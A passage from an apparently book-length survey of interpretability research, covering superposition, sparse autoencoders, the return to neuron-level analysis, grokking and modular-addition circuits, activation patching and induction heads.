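If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. If two are active, the network recovers each at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out.

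Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Let each be present with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two are present and 3 when all three are, so the average is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, which has an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is present 1% of the time, the average error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.0099 without it, some 65 times as much. The two designs have equal error at p = 1/3, and above that it is better to drop a feature. Sharing works well for rare features because it causes errors only when two of them are present at once, and the chance of that shrinks with the square of p.

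Elhage and colleagues found much the same in trained networks. They trained one network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also reports directions that form regular polygons in networks of this kind. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes cases where such a network drops some features from cases where it stores them all.

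A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. This is similar to the compromise in the ten-neuron brain, where letting groups share at most one neuron allowed more concepts without confusion.

Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, because polysemanticity can have other causes, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If one neuron carries x + y and another carries x − y, both respond to two features. Yet there are only two features for two neurons, and half the sum and half the difference of their activations recover x and y exactly. Elhage and colleagues also chose the features and made them rare, and they warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

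### Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it may be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the activations a from one layer of the model and computes

- f = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e)
- â = W_d f + b_d

Here f has many more entries than a, often dozens of times as many. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

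Loss = |a − â|² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term penalizes errors in the copy of the activations, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of feature strength, which pushes most entries to 0. The columns of W_d have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise avoid the second penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns huge.

The penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate features. If one feature is present at strength 1, the autoencoder minimizes (1 − f)² + λf by setting f = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.95 when λ = 0.1. The triangle of features shows a more serious problem. Two of its directions, 120° apart, add up to a vector of length 1 halfway between them. Representing that sum with both features adds a penalty of 2λ, while a dictionary with an extra entry for the combination would add only λ. When two features often occur together, the penalty therefore favors learning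 a third feature for the combination.

In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features. Different features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, web requests and Hebrew text. Raters who didn't know whether they were seeing a neuron or a feature found the features far easier to explain. The typical neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

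In May 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, which could represent things such as racism and the Golden Gate Bridge (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* describes how features responded to images and to text in different languages, and how the bridge feature's nearest neighbours represented other things related to San Francisco and California.

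The researchers could also steer the model by holding feature i at a chosen strength s. They added (s − f_i) times the feature's direction to the activations and let the rest of the model run as usual. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence than a list of examples, since it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. It doesn't quite show that the model relies on the same direction at ordinary strengths, because almost any system behaves oddly that far outside its normal range.

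### Trouble with the dictionaries

The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary, Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them.

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more damaging result from trying to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples, and flags a request if the total is high enough. A probe on the model's raw activations did almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of request. A probe limited to the single best autoencoder feature failed even on the training examples, and one with about 20 features did well on those but distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority,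 and its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, describes a wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team could measure progress.

The test is reasonable for a safety team, but it suits probes. A probe needs someone who already knows what to look for and has examples of it, whereas researchers hoped dictionaries would reveal things nobody had thought to look for.

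Other results cast doubt on that hope too. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only their random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features from one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. If the features were there to be found, two runs should mostly find the same ones. Each run may be finding a different part of a much longer list, or the autoencoders may be dividing the activations in partly arbitrary ways, as with the entry for "both at once". An older kind of autoencoder, which uses the penalty given above, was more consistent between runs.

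Thomas Heap and colleagues went further in 2025 and trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as interpretable on an automated test as those from trained models. A random network still receives real text, so its activations depend on which word is present, and an autoencoder can find a direction for "the". Tony Plate had made the same objection to Elman, that some of the order in a network's activations comes straight from its input. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence about what a network learned in training, unless an untrained network lacks it.

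### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the search for hidden dictionaries had started from a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the best-known evidence for superposition, a car detector in InceptionV1 that fed into a set of dog neurons. In 2019 he and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing information about cars among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He also now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

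In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer. In the new version, which had the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which changing one function in a language model substantially raised the share of neurons that people could label.

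Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test of superposition than any single neuron. If a shortage of neurons makes a network pack unrelated things together, the smallest versions should do this the most. He found instead that their neurons represented broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

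He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or negative, and the two cases may mean different things.

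Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy" and, during training, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" as well. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, since "iy" doesn't occur in the longer phrase. He calls this recursive generalization and counts the additions as extensions of one job. The training history explains the neuron, but it would be hard to guess from "iy" alone what the neuron would later detect. He says that the 90% figure depends on where one draws the line, and that the audits are preliminary.

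Goodfire followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested more of this quantitatively. The team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many "experts", or groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison, because a vague idea of the topic is often enough. In a harder test, the second model had to predict a neuron's activation word by word from its description. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons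 are genuinely polysemantic.

A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), soon complicated the claim that networks use few neurons at a time. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing every model the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, too many for anyone to read for every token even if each neuron were perfectly readable.

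Other researchers doubted the broader conclusion. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that the essay was not a full solution and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

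### Reading what a neuron writes

Earlier work mostly labelled neurons by what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes. Each active neuron in a transformer adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap turned these fixed lists into words using the J-lens, a way to read the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The J-lens estimates how a small change at one layer would, on average, affect the model's output.

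One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is easier to understand from its output than from its inputs. It is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which seems to mix hacking with the Bible, but its output adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

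The 1% figure doesn't contradict the earlier findings about polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can fire in many unrelated situations and still make the same contribution in each. That contribution matters more when explaining why a model wrote a particular word, but a label like "John" isn't enough to predict when the neuron will fire.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind found much the same weakness in autoencoder features.

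### Superposition in the stream, not the neurons

Most neurons could have one job without Elhage and colleagues being wrong about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

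The sizes of real models support the second reason. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all, and they all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, which makes 112 neurons per dimension. If the neurons represent even a tenth as many different features as there are neurons, the stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions, and many of their directions must overlap.

The toy model also resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Its middle layer has no ReLU, so no direction in it is special. Applying a rotation R to the space replaces W with RW, but the output doesn't change because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. In a real layer of neurons, a nonlinearity like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues draw this distinction, but they expected superposition in neurons too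 and showed that a small network could compute absolute values in superposition.

So autoencoders may be less necessary where neurons are available. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. But a description in terms of neurons doesn't show what the residual stream contains at a given moment, and attention reads from that stream when it copies information between positions.

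### Whether different networks learn the same features

Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This assumes that separately trained networks learn the same things. Hofstadter similarly wondered whether different brains contain the same neural complexes.

Simple visual features fit the definition well, since curve detectors turn up in one capable image network after another. Neurons in language models fit it less well. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points, looking for neurons that were active on the same text in each. Only 1–5% of neurons had such counterparts, so most labels written for one model's neurons would not carry over to another. The neurons that did have counterparts were mostly easy to interpret.

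Matching neurons one to one may be too strict. Suppose one network has a single neuron for cars and another has five, each for a different and equally common kind of car. The correlation between the first network's neuron and any one of the five is only about 0.45, even though both networks recognize the same cars. Comparing dictionaries doesn't avoid the problem, because two dictionaries for the same network can have mostly different features.

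Networks look more alike when their patterns are compared, as the three versions of NETtalk did. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both treated the same items as close neighbours. More capable language models agreed more with the vision networks, although they had learned from text alone. But the best score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was measurement noise or a real difference in what the networks had learned.

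## A small network explained almost completely, 2022–2026

A list of a network's features would not show how it gets from a question to an answer, even if every network learned the same ones. Researchers have come closest to explaining this fully in small networks that learn to add numbers round a circle, as on a clock. These networks first attracted attention because they seemed to learn the task suddenly, long after most people would have stopped training them.

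### A late jump on unseen sums

In modular addition, the count starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12 and 10 + 5 = 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of modular sums and similar operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Each network trained on part of a table and had to fill in the rest. A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it had barely improved on the other half, but by about a million it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues called this kind of late jump grokking.

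The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, when the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. Weight decay, which Hinton had used to make his family-tree network readable, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. On some tables, the networks had still only memorized their training examples by the end of training. This happened with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

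When networks were trained on modular addition, plots of their weights sometimes showed the numbers arranged in a circle, which was a clue to what the networks had learned.

### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to get the rest right after about 10,000 passes through the training set. According to their account, it adds a and b as follows:

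1. It turns a into a pair of numbers, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), for each of a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. It does the same for b. Each pair is a point on a circle.
2. It combines the pairs using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p.
3. It compares the result with every candidate answer c, using a similar identity to compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The cosines and sines for c are already in the output weights, so this step needs only a weighted sum.
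4. It adds up these cosines over all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. At k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for a, and −0.90 and −0.43 for b. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of 0.97. Those are the values for 2, the right answer. With k = 1, 2 and 3, the candidates score as follows:

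| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The first wave alone would put the right answer only 0.38 ahead of its neighbours. Together, the three waves put it 3.5 ahead of every other answer, because they all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The network for p = 113 had 56 frequencies to choose from and relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With so few, the waves don't cancel exactly at the wrong answers, but the right answer is the only one where all five peak.

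Nobody would teach addition this way, though the mathematics is old and familiar. Dawson's chord network had learned a similar method, treating notes a fixed interval apart as equivalent.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the error significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others at once reduced the error by 70%, which shows that the network did not depend on them, though the error was already so small that the improvement made no practical difference. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and this raised the error by only 3%.

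The most telling test involved ten directions in the space of neuron activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the error, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27. That is worse than the error from giving all 113 answers equal probability, which is ln 113 = 4.73.

### Slow progress before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for the same waves in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured the error when they kept only those five waves in the output. They also measured the error on the training examples when they removed the waves, which shows how well the network can do by memorization alone.

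| Passes through the training set | Error with only the key waves | Training error without the key waves | Error on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network memorized first, then slowly built the general method while its test results hardly changed. The test results jumped later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until weight decay does this, noise from the memorized solution overwhelms the general one on unseen pairs.

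Steady changes inside a network can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose that on some unseen pair the waves put the right answer ahead by 1, then 2, then 3 at successive stages of training, while leftover memorization gives a wrong answer a bonus of 4, then 3, then 2. The network gets the pair wrong at the first two stages and right at the third. If most unseen pairs cross over at about the same time, accuracy rises sharply even though nothing inside the network changed abruptly.

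This raises the hope of finding similar early signs of the sudden gains that some researchers report as language models grow. But nobody could have computed these measurements during the first training run, because they require knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually build such measures from the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

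Later work has done better on that question. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. Memorizing needs larger weights with every additional example, while the general method needs about the same weights however many examples there are, so weight decay favours the general method only when the training set is large enough. If they are right, a network that has generalized should return to memorizing if training continues on too few examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they predicted this "ungrokking" and then observed it.

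The size of the weights matters in other tasks too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied how training and test error vary with weight size, and used what they found to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives a formula in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the size of the weights in the memorizing solution and their size in the general one. All 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked, and at p = 97 the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition, in line with the formula. There was no delay on a task called sparse parity, as the theory predicted.

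The formula doesn't explain why a network should need so much longer to learn to multiply nonzero numbers modulo p. As Power and colleagues pointed out, this is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The account of the network for p = 113 was convincing, but it didn't show that every network adds this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the name Clock to the algorithm described above and reported a different algorithm in very similar networks.

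The Clock has to multiply a wave for a by a wave for b. Ordinary attention can do this, because it scales information from one position by an amount that can depend on another. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with constant attention, which can only add. These networks seemed to take the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line, or which thin slice of pizza, the midpoint is in. This needs only absolute values, and those are easy for ReLU units because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The score for each frequency becomes

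|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the distance is small, which shrinks the scores of all the answers and makes the right one harder to pick out. With p = 7 and k = 1, the distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 2. At k = 2, however, it is 0.90 for 5 and 2, so a network with several circles can usually handle the pairs that any one circle handles badly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4%.

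Zhong and colleagues gradually turned attention up from constant to normal and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, met a strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

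Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, then examined a part that both accounts had left unexplained. Earlier researchers knew which waves went into the layer of neurons and which came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. In Pizza networks, each neuron's wave has its own shift, φ. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread shifts, adding up their contributions would amount to computing an integral from −π to π:

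∫ relu[cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)] cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the estimate was off by 3–5%. They also proved from the weights, without trying every pair, that the error was at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. This bound is loose, but few explanations of a network come with any guarantee. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron's input and output weights shared a main frequency, as their explanation requires.

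The same work made the distinction between Clock and Pizza less clear. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the Pizza network's overall scores, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The neurons also carried weaker waves at twice their main frequency, which compensated for the Pizza method's weakness on opposite numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They compared 703 trained models and examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds, the input to a first-layer neuron was close to one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, and together these inputs formed the disc of midpoints that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur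 naturally.

If they are right, step 2 of the original account needs correcting for this kind of network, because attention doesn't do the multiplying. The ablations had shown which waves the network needed but not how it combined them, because several ways of combining them would have passed the same tests.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a description that covers all these networks. It resembles an old way of identifying a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 must be 14. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer belongs to every group.

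The theory also says how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks them at random, its chance of putting the right answer clearly ahead of all the others is at least ρ when their number m satisfies

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where a clear lead means more than δm. For an even chance with δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough when p = 113, and eight when p is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

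Whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends partly on how detailed the description should be. Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the procedure it follows doesn't specify exactly when two procedures count as the same. A broad description is useful for recognizing the method in a new network, but explaining why a particular network is less confident about 5 + 2 than 5 + 4 requires a detailed one.

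The method also hasn't fully extended to every related task. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed a generalized version for operations such as combining permutations (ways of rearranging objects). McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and others later studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

### Predicting which waves training will find

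Researchers first worked out the algorithm that a network learns for modular addition, and later developed a theory of why training finds it. This case goes against some researchers' view that people can understand only how a network learns, not what it has learned.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with one layer of 512 hidden neurons, no attention and p = 23. Each neuron starts with a small random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends up with just one. For a simplified version with small starting weights, they proved that the frequencies inside a neuron compete, and that the one that starts out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate.

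A single equation shows why a small head start matters so much. Suppose a neuron's input and output weights are equally strong at some frequency and perfectly aligned. In suitable units, and with λ for the amount of weight decay, the frequency's strength m then changes at the rate

m² − λm.

Without weight decay, a frequency that starts at 0.012 takes off after about 83 units of time, when one that started at 0.010 has only reached 0.06. With weight decay of λ = 0.011, the first still grows but the second shrinks away. The equation is a special case of those Wang, Yao and colleagues derived from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026). They started from how often each answer occurs with each pair of inputs, and derived the waves without assuming them. They also predicted which waves a network would use for exclusive-or, and found them in experiments.

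Wang and colleagues gave 10% of the training examples random answers and varied only the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network memorized everything, including the wrong answers, and failed on unseen pairs. With a little, it learned the wrong answers but also got unseen pairs right. With five times that amount, it added correctly without learning the wrong answers, and with ten times that amount it failed to learn. The same layout and examples can therefore produce very different networks, and in this case a theory helps explain why.

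Other results predict the order of learning or the final scores. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, showed that certain two-layer networks learn waves one after another, starting with those that are strongest in the encoding of the numbers. He and colleagues proved that if a network has a balanced set of neurons for every frequency, its score for each c is proportional to −1, plus p/2 if c is the right answer, plus p/4 if c equals 2a, and plus p/4 if c equals 2b (all modulo p). For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the right answer gets 2.5. There are false peaks at 3 and 1, which are 2 × 5 and 2 × 4 modulo 7, and each gets 0.75. All other candidates get −1. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends this result to a wider family of operations, with the same false peaks.

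These are predictions about what training will produce, which Hinton or Sejnowski could not have made about their networks. But they apply to simple designs, often with very small starting weights and squared activations in place of ReLU, and don't yet cover the transformers in which researchers first saw grokking.

### What made this network tractable

The task made the network much easier to explain. As *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) notes, the table is finite, so researchers can check every unseen input exactly, much as they can with one of Hillis's sorting programs. They can't do this for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which can receive about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of just ten tokens.

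Researchers also understood the task in advance, as they had with most of the small networks of the 1980s. When they saw waves in the weights, they could look for trigonometric identities that turn waves into sums. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to summarize a legal contract or notice sarcasm, so researchers might find it hard to recognize a correct mechanism for either.

The network performed only one task, and deleting everything except the five key waves improved it. Doing anything like that to a language model would destroy most of its abilities. *Assign and Add* (2026) takes a first step towards explaining networks that do more, by examining a model that has to work out the values of variables before adding them. The paper reports a neuron whose activations closely match the known formula for modular addition, so researchers can still find the mechanism inside a larger task, at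 least when they know what to look for.

Small networks are also cheap to retrain. Yip and colleagues trained 151 of them, each in 11–12 minutes on one graphics card, so they could check how often their explanation held. Retraining a leading language model even ten times would be far too expensive. Although these networks were tiny, Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on one task.

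Even with this network, researchers didn't face the hardest form of the prediction test, which is predicting outputs on unfamiliar inputs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that trained networks with equally low error can give different outputs on such inputs, as the two exclusive-or networks did on sensor readings. A network that adds modulo 113 has no such inputs, because it has no symbol for a 114th number.

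## Tracing how language models compute an answer, 2021–2026

Researchers cannot yet take apart a whole language model as they did the networks that add round a circle, so they usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as naming the city where a monument stands, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Labelled neurons and features are a good place to start, but a part can respond to the right thing without affecting the answer. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a neuron that is active for Italian monuments might supply the answer, or it might do something unrelated, such as making words about tourism more likely a few sentences later. To find out, an experimenter has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the answer changes.

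### Copying activations between runs

Ablation is a rather crude way to do this. The part of a model that carries the landmark's name may also carry the fact that the text is in English and that it is about a location, and switching the part off removes all of these at once. Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces the part's activations with those from a similar run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure roughly as follows:

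1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations in one place, such as the neurons of one layer, with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other places in the model.

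The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the second prompt is the Colosseum sentence in Italian, patching finds where the model represents the language of the text, not the landmark. The same is true of the hand-made exclusive-or network, where h1 means "at least one input is 1" and h2 means "both inputs are 1". With inputs 1 and 0, the network outputs 1. Copying h2 from a run on 1 and 1 changes the output to 0, while copying h1 from that run changes nothing. If the copies come from a run on 0 and 0 instead, copying h1 changes the output and copying h2 doesn't.

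The direction of copying between the clean run, which gives the right answer, and the corrupted run, which doesn't, also matters. If the answer needs two parts, A and B, copying either one from the corrupted run into the clean run makes the answer wrong. Copying only A from the clean run into the corrupted run doesn't correct the answer, because B is still wrong. If either part is enough by itself, copying one clean part into the corrupted run corrects the answer, and copying one corrupted part into the clean run leaves the answer right.

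A patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the relevant information may have been in both the patched part and a second part of the model. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, oversimplifies when it says that such a result means the information was elsewhere in the model.

### Induction heads

The attention step, which copies information between positions in the text, consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The better the match, the more of that earlier position's information, called its value, the head copies.

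In 2021, researchers studying tiny transformers with two layers of attention and no ordinary neurons found a pair of heads that continue repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which such a model tends to continue with "sat on the mat". It gets the first of those words like this:

1. In the first layer, a head copies into each position the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information "comes after *cat*".
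2. In the second layer, at the second "cat", the query of another head matches keys that carry "comes after *cat*". The head therefore attends to "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" and raises its score as the next token.

The head in the second layer is the induction head. Repeating the steps at "sat" gives "on". The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens they are, so it also works on sequences that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict it. Tiny models with only one layer of attention don't have induction heads, because the second step needs the result of the first.

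Language models usually predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, since they have more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and suggest that induction heads, including some that match similar words as well as identical ones, might be responsible for most of it. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, at the same point as a sharp improvement in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that the heads cause most in-context learning was only correlational, so something else that forms at the same time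 might be responsible.

Later experiments filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one artificial task, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance when the researchers switched off all their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence, but only for a task made of repeated patterns, where induction heads should matter most. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are correlated with another type, function-vector heads. A correlation between induction heads and in-context learning could therefore partly reflect the effect of function-vector heads.

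In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer moves its weights along only 19 directions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### Who gets the drink

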